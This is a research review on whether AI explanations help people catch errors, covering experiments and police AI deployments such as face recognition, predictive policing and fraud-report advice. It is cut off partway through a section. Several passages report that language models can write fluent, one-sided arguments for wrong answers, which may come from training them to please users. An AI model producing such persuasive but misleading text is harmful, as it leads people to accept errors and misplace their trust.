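People may not check an explanation even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from a correct answer. They tested this in five online experiments with 731 participants, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the correct exit 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone found it in a pilot. When the AI was wrong, the route it showed went through a wall.

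| What the researchers changed | Effect on how often people accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Highlighted the route in a small or medium maze | No clear change |
| Highlighted the route in a large maze | Fell |
| Wrote the route out in words ("left, up, right…") | No clear change |
| Coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall | Fell to zero |
| Paid 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct answer | Fell |

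In a small maze, people could find the exit almost as easily as they could check the AI's route. In a large maze, highlighting the AI's route saved them a lot of work and seemed to make them more accurate. The written directions contained the same information, but matching them to the maze was tedious. In another experiment, participants could give up part of their reward for an explanation, and they were willing to give up about 19 more credits out of 100 for the highlighted route than for the written one.

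Only 15 people saw the blue line, so the true rate of overreliance with it may not be zero. Software that can detect when a route crosses a wall could also withhold that route instead of showing it with the error marked. The result shows that people will reject an answer when the error is obvious, but developers can seldom mark errors so clearly, because a face recognition system that could identify its false matches would not raise those alerts.

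Errors were also easier to catch in the maze tasks than in police work for other reasons. Every wrong answer came with an explanation that contained a visible mistake, whereas many heatmaps contain none. The participants were at home and under no threat, while an officer with a few seconds to act has more to lose by taking time to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to high-stakes decisions, so although higher pay made participants more careful, the serious consequences of a wrongful stop may not do the same for officers.

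### Spotting an error may require knowing the answer

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people short biographies and asked whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI that was right 73.7% of the time suggested an answer. About half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. The researchers rated each biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without AI help.

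When the decision was easy, people who saw highlights were less likely to agree with a wrong suggestion than people who saw only the suggestion. The advantage shrank as the decisions got harder, and for the hardest ones the trend reversed. In the maze experiments, by contrast, explanations helped only when the task was hard, but "hard" meant something different there. A large maze takes a lot of work but has one exit that anybody can confirm, whereas a hard biography might fit both a physician and a surgeon, and highlighting the word "patients" doesn't help people decide between them.

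The evidence for this pattern is not especially strong. The overall link between difficulty and the effect of highlights was only just statistically significant. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the biographies into easy, medium and hard, they found no significant difference within any group between how much the AI's wrong suggestions misled people with highlights and without them. Wrong suggestions misled people somewhat even on the easiest biographies, with or without highlights. The analysis also left out correct suggestions, so it cannot show whether highlights improved decisions overall.

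In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, explanations of wrong advice did the most harm to students who had first chosen the right drug. The type of explanation may account for the difference. Highlights only point to words the reader can already see, whereas a paragraph of medical reasoning can supply an argument the reader had not thought of and cannot easily answer.

If Zhang and colleagues are right, highlights help people catch the mistakes they were already most likely to catch. That can still be useful when there are too many cases to examine each one closely. Zhang and colleagues suggest content moderation, where a person supervises many simple decisions. Sorting seized photographs for weapons is a similar job, and a reviewer who saw a highlighted banana labelled as a handgun would need no training to reject the label. The same reviewer would find it much harder to spot a mistake from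 the highlights when comparing two men who look alike.

### Bad explanations of good advice

Correct advice can also come with a wrong explanation. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. The AI's advice was always correct, but one group saw explanations that described features of a different style. After 12 buildings, everyone classified 6 more without help.

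| Group | Correct with AI | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at any stage | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice with correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice with incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

The researchers call this a misinformation effect and conclude that incorrect explanations impair what people learn, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. While they had the AI's help, people given incorrect explanations did significantly worse than those given correct ones, but not significantly worse than those who saw only the advice. The gap of 9 points in the later test would not pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even the group with incorrect explanations did better in that test than people who had never had help, presumably because that group had seen 12 correctly labelled buildings.

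Participants' own descriptions of the three styles showed a clearer sign of harm. A language model marked the descriptions, and people who had read incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for people who had seen only the advice. Some had evidently learned to give the right answer for the wrong reason. A police force that used an AI system's explanations to train officers to compare faces could have the same problem, and would not notice it from the officers' results as long as the system was available and correct.

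In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues found that a bad explanation can also make people reject good advice. They gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated chatbot. In one puzzle, the chatbot correctly chose "flowers" as the odd word out, but explained that the other words were colours, when they were the names of flowers. Students were significantly less accurate when a correct answer came with a misleading explanation, but not significantly less confident, and the weakest students were affected most. The study was small, and the misleading explanations came with different puzzles from the sound ones, so some of the gap could reflect harder puzzles.

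Expertise helps people notice a bad explanation, but it does not always lead them to the right decision. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) recruited 136 people with an interest in birds or nature and used a test to divide them into experts and non-experts. The participants identified 12 birds, first alone and then with advice from an AI that identified half of them correctly. Some participants also saw three example photographs with the advice, which did not always show the species the AI had named.

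| | Photographs matched the advice | Photographs did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Experts kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong | 29% | 57% |
| Non-experts kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong | 4% | 6% |
| Experts switched from a wrong first answer to correct advice | 56% | 40% |
| Non-experts switched from a wrong first answer to correct advice | 91% | 65% |

When the AI was wrong and its photographs did not fit its answer, experts could tell there was a problem. When the photographs did fit, experts abandoned 71% of their correct first answers for the AI's wrong one. A supplier who improved a system's explanations without improving its accuracy could therefore make its errors harder for skilled people to catch. But mismatched photographs also made people, especially non-experts, less likely to follow correct advice.

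### Text that sounds right

Language models can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer, and readers often struggle to tell good arguments from bad ones. In the bird experiment, other participants read written explanations instead of seeing photographs. Non-experts with a wrong first answer switched to correct advice 89% of the time when the text described the bird correctly and 86% of the time when it did not. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment by Si and colleagues in which people who received explanations from ChatGPT became less accurate on the questions ChatGPT got wrong.

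*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, published in May 2026, compares several kinds of text that accompany a model's answers. The researchers gave 125 high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most of them knew enough to follow but not to solve. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

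One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth group read an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth read arguments for and against it.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
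| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The researchers conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The table does not support this for traces, because people who saw them accepted many more correct answers but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by 3.8 points. Each group had just 25 people, and the main text gives no significance tests. The study is better evidence that one-sided text did little to help people reject errors than that it made people much more likely to accept them.

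Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 57% for the reasoning trace. But a different model had written the one-sided argument afterwards, so it could not describe how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answer. Being confused by a trace seems to have been a useful warning. When people found a trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of answers and judged correctly 67% of the time, compared with 87% and 56% when they found it helpful.

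The researchers suspect that traces persuade because they resemble a human expert's working, and one-sided arguments because developers train language models to satisfy their users. The experiment tested neither idea. It also deliberately used a setting where people could not verify the answers, whereas police officers often can if they have the time and know where to look.

### What helps people find errors, and what it costs

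Giving people the evidence behind an answer is the most direct remedy. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the two documents behind the verdict. They rated these documents the most useful source of information, whether the system was right or wrong and whether or not it gave an explanation. Those who trusted the system less relied more on the documents.

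But reading takes time. In a pilot, people concentrated so much on the documents that they largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. An officer at a station entrance has far less time than that, though a detective deciding whether to seek a warrant may have several hours. People may also skip the reading if they can. Participants in the main experiment used the documents less when they had a written explanation, although they went back to them when the explanation seemed weak. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, listing sources was associated with less overreliance, but people opened a source only 22–28% of the time. They may have been responding more to the names of reputable sources than to their contents. *Is That Clear?* (2026) adds that both explanations and sources can make people less willing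 to ask follow-up questions.

Of the texts tested in the false-trust study, the researchers credit only arguments on both sides with making people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Compared with the one-sided argument, they reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 points and acceptance of correct answers by 6.3. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, the two-sided version would produce more correct judgements when the system was right less than about 64% of the time, and the one-sided version would produce more above that. For a police force with a very accurate system, showing both sides would therefore cause more errors than it prevented, because officers would reject more correct advice.

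Two-sided explanations have also had mixed results in other studies. Bansal and colleagues' adaptive version did not significantly improve accuracy, and the list of five diagnoses led radiologists to accept more errors. In the false-trust study, people who said they already knew how to answer a problem were right 80% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and 62% of the time when they read both sides, though this comparison rests on few judgements. People who already know the answer may not benefit from reading a well-written argument against it.

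Fok and Weld describe a more radical version in which the system sets out evidence for and against several options without recommending one. This removes an answer that people might accept too readily, but it also loses the time that an answer would save. In a search of a crowd, the software must still single people out before anyone can weigh the evidence about them.

A statement of uncertainty takes almost no time to read. According to *Is That Clear?*, people rely less on a language model's answer when it includes a first-person expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but". That will improve decisions only if the model expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong. Otherwise, people will reject correct answers too. A numerical confidence score can help people trust a system more in the cases where it is more reliable. But *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites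 a 2020 experiment in which such scores did not make decisions more accurate, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. A face recognition system's similarity score is even less informative, because it does not account for the base rate.

Another approach is to have people make their own judgement before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a term that also covers making people wait for the AI's advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduced reliance on both wrong and correct predictions. Like the error-exposing explanation described earlier, it should therefore be most valuable for systems that are often wrong. Participants also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a police force that asked its officers which design they preferred could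 easily pick the wrong one.

In live facial recognition, officers judge a match only after the software has flagged it. To get independent judgements, a police force would have to mix in pairs of photographs that the software had rejected and ask officers to judge every pair without seeing the scores. If half the pairs were rejected ones, officers would have to make twice as many comparisons, while the people the software had flagged kept moving through the crowd.

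## How do police officers and the public respond to explained police AI?

The measurements for the break-even formula would ideally come from police officers using systems of different accuracy, but none of the police studies below compares a more accurate system with a less accurate one, and only one scores participants' decisions as right or wrong. The studies do show what officers and members of the public tend to do with explained advice, which is enough to work out when accuracy would matter.

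### Officers trying to intercept a suspect

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, gave 124 Dutch police officers an online survey about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case the suspects had fled, and officers had to choose between two places to intercept them. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the places. The officers made 294 choices with its help.

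The researchers had interviewed officers to find out which location most of them would choose anyway. After the robbery, for example, the suspects drove off in a fast car, and Dutch officers know that such suspects often take the motorway. The system recommended either the motorway entrance or the other location, with or without a one-sentence reason. The reason was that robbers often flee by the motorway or, for the other location, that it would stop the suspects from escaping into the neighbouring town.

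Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. The table shows the averages.

| Recommendation | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matched officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Contradicted it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

When the AI contradicted officers' judgement, their trust in it fell by 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explanations raised trust by 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not trust AI blindly but show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports existing beliefs.

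The finding that explanations made no difference is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.13 points to a gain of 0.40, so explanations could matter as much as whether the system agrees with the officers. Nearly all of the apparent gain came when the system contradicted the officers, which is when officers most need an explanation, although this pattern was not statistically significant either. The explanations also gave officers no new information about the suspects, and they offered a plausible reason for each location, so they could not help officers choose between locations.

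The effect of agreement is also uncertain. Among officers who saw no explanation, those whose advice matched their judgement also trusted technology in general more, by 0.57 points, which is about as large as the difference in their trust in the recommendation. The researchers think this difference in general trust had little influence, and that the experiment itself may have caused it. But the survey may also have understated the effect of agreement, because in one of its three scenarios officers had no usual judgement for the advice to contradict. Selten's thesis on the same experiment, *Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms* (2021), reports that officers who received no recommendation in that scenario split evenly between the two burglary locations.

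Officers' trust in the advice was only weakly related to whether they followed it. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following the advice by a factor of about 1.3. According to the paper's simpler regression, an officer with a trust rating of 4.73 would follow the advice 56% of the time, and one with a rating of 5.26 would follow it 59% of the time. This calculation could miss some effects of disagreement, because an officer may trust the advice and still go where they had already planned to go.

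Surveys are also poorly suited to detecting automation bias. Selten's thesis notes that a heavy mental workload is one of its main causes, and that a survey cannot reproduce the pressure of a real pursuit. The later paper adds that automation bias mainly occurs where people have long used highly reliable systems. Officers who had seen a system succeed for years might defer to it more readily than officers using a mock system for the first time.

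### What confirmation bias does to a good system and a bad one

Selten and colleagues did not define either location as correct, so their experiment cannot show whether officers chose well. To illustrate the effect of confirmation bias, suppose officers working alone choose the right location 70% of the time and follow the system only when it agrees with them. The table shows what happens to 100 recommendations if the officers' errors are unrelated to the system's.

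| | System is 90% accurate | System is 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 63 | 42 |
| Correct advice rejected | 27 | 18 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 7 | 28 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 3 | 12 |
| Officers' correct decisions | 70 | 70 |

The officers are right 70 times with either system, because they always do what they would have done without it. If they had followed all the advice, they would have made 20 more correct decisions with the good system and 10 fewer with the bad one. Ignoring the advice therefore prevents a bad system from making their decisions worse, but it also prevents a good one from improving them.

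It is also an unreliable safeguard, since officers catch an error only if they already disagree with the recommendation. The table assumes that they often will, but a system trained on police records may have learned the same habits as the officers. In the worst case, officers would make all 10 of the 90% accurate system's errors themselves, so they would catch none of them and still reject 20 correct recommendations. Selten and colleagues similarly worry that officers will not correct prejudice in a system if they share it.

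Real officers sometimes give way. If *s* is the officers' own accuracy, *a* is the system's, and *d* is the share of disagreements in which officers switch to the system's answer, regardless of who is right, then

accuracy with the system = *s* + *d*(*a* − *s*).

This is because an officer who gives way to the system gains a correct decision when only the system was right and loses one when only the officer was right. The difference in frequency between these two cases is always *a* − *s*. Suppose a persuasive explanation raises *d* from 20% to 50%. It adds 6 percentage points to officers' accuracy with the 90% accurate system and subtracts 3 with the 60% accurate one. The break-even accuracy for such an explanation is the officers' own accuracy, here 70%. A force that wants to persuade its officers to accept AI advice therefore has to know how often they are right without it, which few of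 the experiments on trust would show.

### Choosing where to patrol

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) used a task with right and wrong answers. The participants were 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public with no police experience. In each of eight rounds, they had three minutes to decide which area on a map the police should patrol. They read investigation notes, made a choice, saw an AI assistant's choice, and then made a final decision. They gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, but did not learn their score until the end.

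One group saw only the AI's choice, while the others also saw an explanation as text, graphics or both. The explanation included the AI's confidence, the factors that contributed most to its choice (such as past crimes or the weather), and a similar earlier case.

The researchers decided in advance whether the notes and the AI would point to the right area. Every participant had the same mix.

| Which source was right | Number of rounds |
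|---|---|
| Both the notes and the AI | 2 |
| Only the AI | 2 |
| Only the notes | 3 |
| Neither | 1 |

The AI was therefore right in four rounds and the notes in five. The researchers also varied how much experience of the area the participant supposedly had and how good the AI's data was. The notes were right in all four rounds with long experience, but in only one of the four with little experience. The AI was right in two of the four rounds with good data and two of the four with poor data, so an accurate explanation of the data's quality could not have helped participants tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones.

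No form of explanation improved any of the four measures of appropriate trust among the members of the public. One of these measures was whether people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. People rated the graphics and the combined version as more useful than no explanation, but did not trust the AI significantly more. Given how the rounds worked, these results are weak evidence of what an explanation could do if it contained a real clue to the AI's mistakes.

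The retired officers who saw text and graphics together trusted the AI more than the other groups did, but their decisions were no better. Their average trust rating was 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other groups. Mehrotra and colleagues call this rise in trust worrying. It would be worrying if it were real, but the 12 officers were divided among four groups, with about three in each, so one officer's high rating could account for it. The sample was also unusual, since the officers were 65 to 70 years old and had mostly held senior posts, and only two had heard of or used AI in predictive policing. The researchers recruited retired officers because serving officers were reluctant to take part during the debate about the EU's AI Act.

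On average, the officers chose the right area in about four of the eight rounds, and the members of the public in about three. Always following the notes would have given five right choices, and always following the AI would have given four, so the public did worse than if they had always followed either one.

The participants' comments suggest that officers and the public go wrong in different ways. Half of the officers wrote that they followed their own reasoning before looking at the AI's recommendation, much like the officers in the survey about fleeing suspects. Members of the public were more likely to take the AI's answer directly. Twelve of them said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they went along with the AI because working out whether it was right took too much effort. In the false-trust study, by contrast, people rejected most answers when they found the reasoning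 unhelpful. Given these differing results, a police force cannot count on a confusing explanation to make people cautious.

### Warning people that an AI may be biased

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) told people about an AI system's bias instead of the reasons for its recommendations. They asked 48 Americans without relevant expertise to grant or deny parole to prisoners whose criminal histories came from real court data. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart showing how unfairly the AI treated one ethnic group.

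The researchers made the recommendations right exactly half the time and generated the charts with random numbers, so neither could help anyone predict who would reoffend. People's accuracy stayed at about 60%. They agreed with the AI in 59% of cases without the chart and 57% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The paper's main claim is that the charts made decisions fairer. The average gap between participants' accuracy on Black and white prisoners was 27 points when they worked alone, 17 with the AI, and 11 with the AI and the chart. But a person who judges only four Black and four white prisoners is likely to show a large gap by luck. If unbiased people were right 60% of the time, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The observed gaps are no larger than these. Daish and colleagues report a simulation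 in which the unequal numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but the observed gaps are so close to those expected by chance that it is doubtful the charts reduced anyone's bias.

The share of parole refusals that were correct also rose, from 45% when people worked alone to 63% with the chart. The 45% figure seems inconsistent with an overall accuracy of 60%. Half of the prisoners reoffended, so anyone who was right in more than half of all cases must also have been right in more than half of their refusals. The small number of decisions may have distorted this result too.

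### Telling fraud victims not to file a report

Police AI sometimes advises members of the public directly. According to *Transparency in action* (2026), guidance from the UN crime research institute UNICRI, the public remains cautious about police AI, and trust in the police strongly influences whether people accept it. Research on a Dutch system suggests that explanations can also have a large effect.

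The Dutch police's Intelligent Crime Reporting tool assesses reports of online trade fraud, such as fake web shops, and advises some people against filing. In the live system, 72% of those people filed a report anyway. Esther Nieuwenhuizen, a researcher on Utrecht University's ALGOPOL project, then rewrote the explanations to say why each case did not count as fraud, for example because the shop was on a police list of trustworthy sellers or the buyer had not waited long enough. ALGOPOL's *Increasing trust in the police* says that such an explanation could reduce the share who file to 9.4%.

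The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 72% comes from people who believed they had been cheated and the 9.4% from participants in an experiment, who had lost no money. The project had no results yet on whether the new wording worked as well in practice.

Even if it did, greater compliance would help only when the advice was right. Suppose the tool tells 1,000 people not to file, and the new explanation reduces filing from 72% to 9.4% whether or not the advice is right.

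| Share of this advice that is right | Extra unnecessary reports avoided | Extra genuine reports lost |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 595 | 31 |
| 70% | 438 | 188 |

For every genuine report they lose, the police avoid 19 unnecessary ones with the more accurate tool but only about two with the less accurate one. The total number of reports filed falls by 626 with either tool, so a force that measured success by compliance could not tell them apart.

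The victims who stop filing would also be hard to find afterwards. A person told that they have not waited long enough can check the date of their order, but a person told that the police consider a shop trustworthy cannot check the police's list. If someone accepts that second explanation, the police lose a report that might have shown the list was wrong.

*Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments, with 717 and 1,005 participants, that used a mock version of a police AI tool. In the first, explanations greatly increased trust. In the second, adding instructions on what people could do instead increased it a little further. All participants received the same recommendation, so the experiments could not test whether the effect of explanations depends on the tool's accuracy.

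Accounts of the first experiment differ on whether the content of the explanation mattered. ALGOPOL reports that reasons for the specific decision had a substantial effect on trust and that a description of the procedure had only a small one. The 2021 abstract reports limited variation between the types of explanation. The published version, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024), concludes that any explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. It suggests that people may respond to the government's effort to explain itself, regardless of the explanation's content. If so, explanations of wrong and correct advice would be about equally persuasive, as assumed in the table.

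### What police staff want, and what else affects them

Police employees who worked with the same crime-reporting tool were less impressed. Nieuwenhuizen, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *ALGOPOL*, report that the tool helped staff by structuring information, but that its advice was not relevant to their work. Better explanations of that advice would presumably not have helped them much.

*Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement* (Herrewijnen, Loerakker et al., 2024) studied Dutch police employees who used a text classification system. The employees cared a great deal about whether an explanation was useful and easy to use, and less about whether it made the model understandable. This preference is reasonable for people with many documents to sort, and a force that ignores it may end up with explanations that nobody reads. But it is weaker evidence of which explanations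 lead to correct decisions, because people in the cognitive-forcing experiment described earlier performed best with the designs they liked least.

Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, draw on research at the Dutch police's AI laboratory to argue that explanation is one of several things that affect whether an officer relies on AI appropriately. Others include the characteristics of the person, the task and the organisation. Selten and colleagues cite a comparison of similar crime-prediction systems that illustrates the organisation's effect. Dutch officers treated the system as a "helping hand", while German officers could less easily depart from its recommendations. The same explanation of a wrong prediction would probably do less damage in the Dutch force, where an officer who noticed the mistake was freer to disregard the prediction.

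Bruijnes and colleagues also say that a good explanation should help an officer decide whether to follow a recommendation, reject it or cross-check it. The officers in the interception survey could only follow or reject the recommendations. On a real call, they might have radioed a colleague near the motorway to ask whether the car had passed. The answer would have been better evidence than their own hunch or the reason the system gave.

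## How accurate are police AI systems in operation, and can explanations make up for their errors?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers knew or decided how often the AI would be right. A police force has to find out for itself how accurate its system is, and the answer may be very different from the developer's figure. Public records show how often several systems in Britain and the United States failed, and why.

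### Scores for future violence

In 2019, the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), a Home Office project led by West Midlands Police, was preparing to use a model called Most Serious Violence. The model would score people already known to the police on how likely they were to commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. It drew on crime reports, intelligence, custody records and information about organised crime groups.

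An ethics committee examined the plans on behalf of the force and the West Midlands police and crime commissioner (PCC), the elected official who oversees it. According to the PCC's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), NDAS trained the model on data from before 2014 and tested it on data from 2015 and 2016. Its precision, the share of flagged people who went on to commit such an offence, was 54% in the West Midlands and 74% in West Yorkshire.

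A superintendent told the committee that the data covered about 2.4 million people, of whom roughly 1,300 had committed a first offence of this kind. A precision of 54% would be about 1,000 times better than picking people at random, and the superintendent called it an unprecedented opportunity to intervene. But according to the West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2019), almost all committee members thought 54% seemed very low. They worried about harm to people whom the model wrongly flagged. They also asked how many of the correctly flagged people officers already considered high risk, which NDAS had not finished checking.

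The 54% figure itself turned out to be unreliable. By spring 2020, NDAS had found coding errors that made the model unviable, according to the West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2020), a record of the committee's questions and the project's replies.

Explanations probably would not have exposed these errors. NDAS planned a dashboard to show officers which indicators had raised a person's score, and intended to tell people in plain language why it had chosen them for an intervention. It had also asked a forensic psychologist whether the indicators fitted clinical experience and published research. That was a reasonable way to check whether the reasons were plausible, but past offending and violent associates look like plausible reasons for a high score whether the model is right 54% of the time or 5%.

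NDAS returned in July 2020 with a reworked model that picked out the 100 people at highest risk. The superintendent reported early signs that one version was more precise than the force's own decisions. According to the West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2020), the committee unanimously advised rejecting the project, partly because NDAS had not explained why it considered the model accurate enough. The West Midlands PCC's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022) states that a later NDAS tool for violent crime made no predictions. The programme closed when its funding ended in September 2022, according to the West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2023).

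### Predicting where crime will happen

Geolitica, a US company formerly called PredPol, predicted where crimes would happen rather than who would be involved. Every day in 2018, its software made 80 predictions for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Each prediction was for one type of crime, during a police shift of almost 12 hours, in a square about 500 feet across.

The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) compared these predictions with crimes reported to the police over ten months. It counted a prediction as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type at the predicted place and time.

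| Type of crime | Predictions | Share that were correct | Reported crimes that the software predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 20 of 139 |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 8 of 116 |
| All types predicted | 23,631 | Under 0.5% | 34 of 336 |

Plainfield was a good place for this test because its officers rarely acted on the predictions. When officers patrol a predicted location and no crime occurs, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the patrol prevented the crime. The Markup left out the 129 predictions where an officer happened to be present.

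The headline of The Markup's accompanying news story, *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023), is fair, but the success rate of under 0.5% is not the best evidence for it. Plainfield had only about one relevant reported crime a day, so most of the 80 daily predictions were bound to be wrong. Even if each of the 336 crimes had matched exactly one prediction, the success rate would have been only 1.4%.

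Unreported crime also makes the software look less accurate than it was. The Markup cites a federal estimate that only 41% of victims of violent crime told the police. Even if the software predicted unreported robberies and assaults as well as reported ones, fewer than 2% of its predictions for robbery and assault would have been correct.

A better measure is the share of crimes the software predicted, which was 10%. To judge that figure, a force would have to compare it with the share an experienced officer could predict by choosing the same number of squares. The Markup did not test this, but it quotes a police chief in Elgin, Illinois, whose officers thought their own predictions were similar to the software's. Similarly, an analyst proposing a map of future knife crime in the West Midlands told the ethics committee that some of the hotspots had been in and around city centres for 20 years.

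The Plainfield predictions listed places and types of crime without giving reasons. Reasons would probably have made little difference. An officer might have learned that a square was listed because of recent burglaries nearby, but that could be true of many squares on the list, and it would not show which of them would be burgled that night.

### Face recognition

UK police forces make more than 25,000 face recognition searches a month. Each search compares a picture of a suspect, for example from a security camera, with over 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the software and found that, at some settings, it was much more likely to suggest the wrong person for some groups than for others.

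Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the false positive rates, which in this kind of test are the share of searches that return a match even though the person searched for is not in the database.

| Person in the picture | False positive rate | Wrong matches in 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4% | 400 |
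| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

An average for the whole population would not show these differences, and neither would an explanation of a single match. A heatmap over a Black woman's face might accurately show which features the software used, but the officer would also need to know that matches for Black women are wrong far more often than matches for white people.

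The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed not to have been told about the bias earlier. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully argued for keeping the biased system. A force is likely to make this mistake if it counts leads without counting how many are correct.

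In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, after a facial recognition search suggested him as a suspect in a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away, which he had never visited. Prospect's *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that he spent 10 hours in a cell, and that when he finally saw the picture of the burglar and asked whether it looked like him, the officers laughed because it looked so unlike him. Choudhury thought the burglar looked about 10 years younger than him. Thames Valley Police accepted that bias in the technology might have contributed to the arrest, but denied racial profiling, saying that officers had compared the images themselves beforehand. The force also denies that the arrest was unlawful, according to Biometric Update's *London testing facial recognition app for police as another false match surfaces*.

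This failure to check was not isolated. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that some officers had treated the software's scores as entirely accurate and failed to make further inquiries. *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, a UA.News summary of the Guardian's coverage, adds that some investigators did not understand that a match is intelligence rather than evidence. The score is the simplest explanation an officer receives, and these officers misread it as proof.

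Live facial recognition can have a much lower false positive rate. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* describes two tests of the software used in Essex. The NPL found one false positive for every 57,000 faces with a watchlist of 1,800 photographs, and one for every 5,700 with a watchlist ten times as long. A force can therefore make the same software much less accurate by adding photographs to its watchlist.

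Small false alert rates also add up over millions of scans. Prospect reports that UK forces scanned 8.6 million faces in 2025. If every force had used the Essex software, there would have been about 150 false alerts with the short watchlist or 1,500 with the long one.

The software missed many more people in realistic conditions than in the NPL's test, where it recognised 89% of people on the watchlist. When University of Cambridge researchers tested Essex Police's system with paid actors, it recognised 50.7% of them at the force's usual threshold. Essex Police paused its deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

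Even a rare false alert can be hard on the person it misidentifies. In February 2024, a Metropolitan Police camera at London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime volunteer who worked with teenagers, to a man wanted for a serious assault. *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026) reports that the wanted man was Thompson's brother and that Thompson was the victim of the assault. Officers let him go after 30 minutes, when he found photographs of his passport on his phone. His legal challenge to the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology failed in April 2026.

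### Finding children at risk

Errors are harder to count when a system is meant to find victims, because the authorities never learn of many victims. Avon and Somerset Police built at least 23 predictive models, including one for the risk of becoming a victim of domestic abuse. Wilding and Burgess's *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted* gives the most detail on two models designed to identify children in Bristol at risk of sexual or criminal exploitation.

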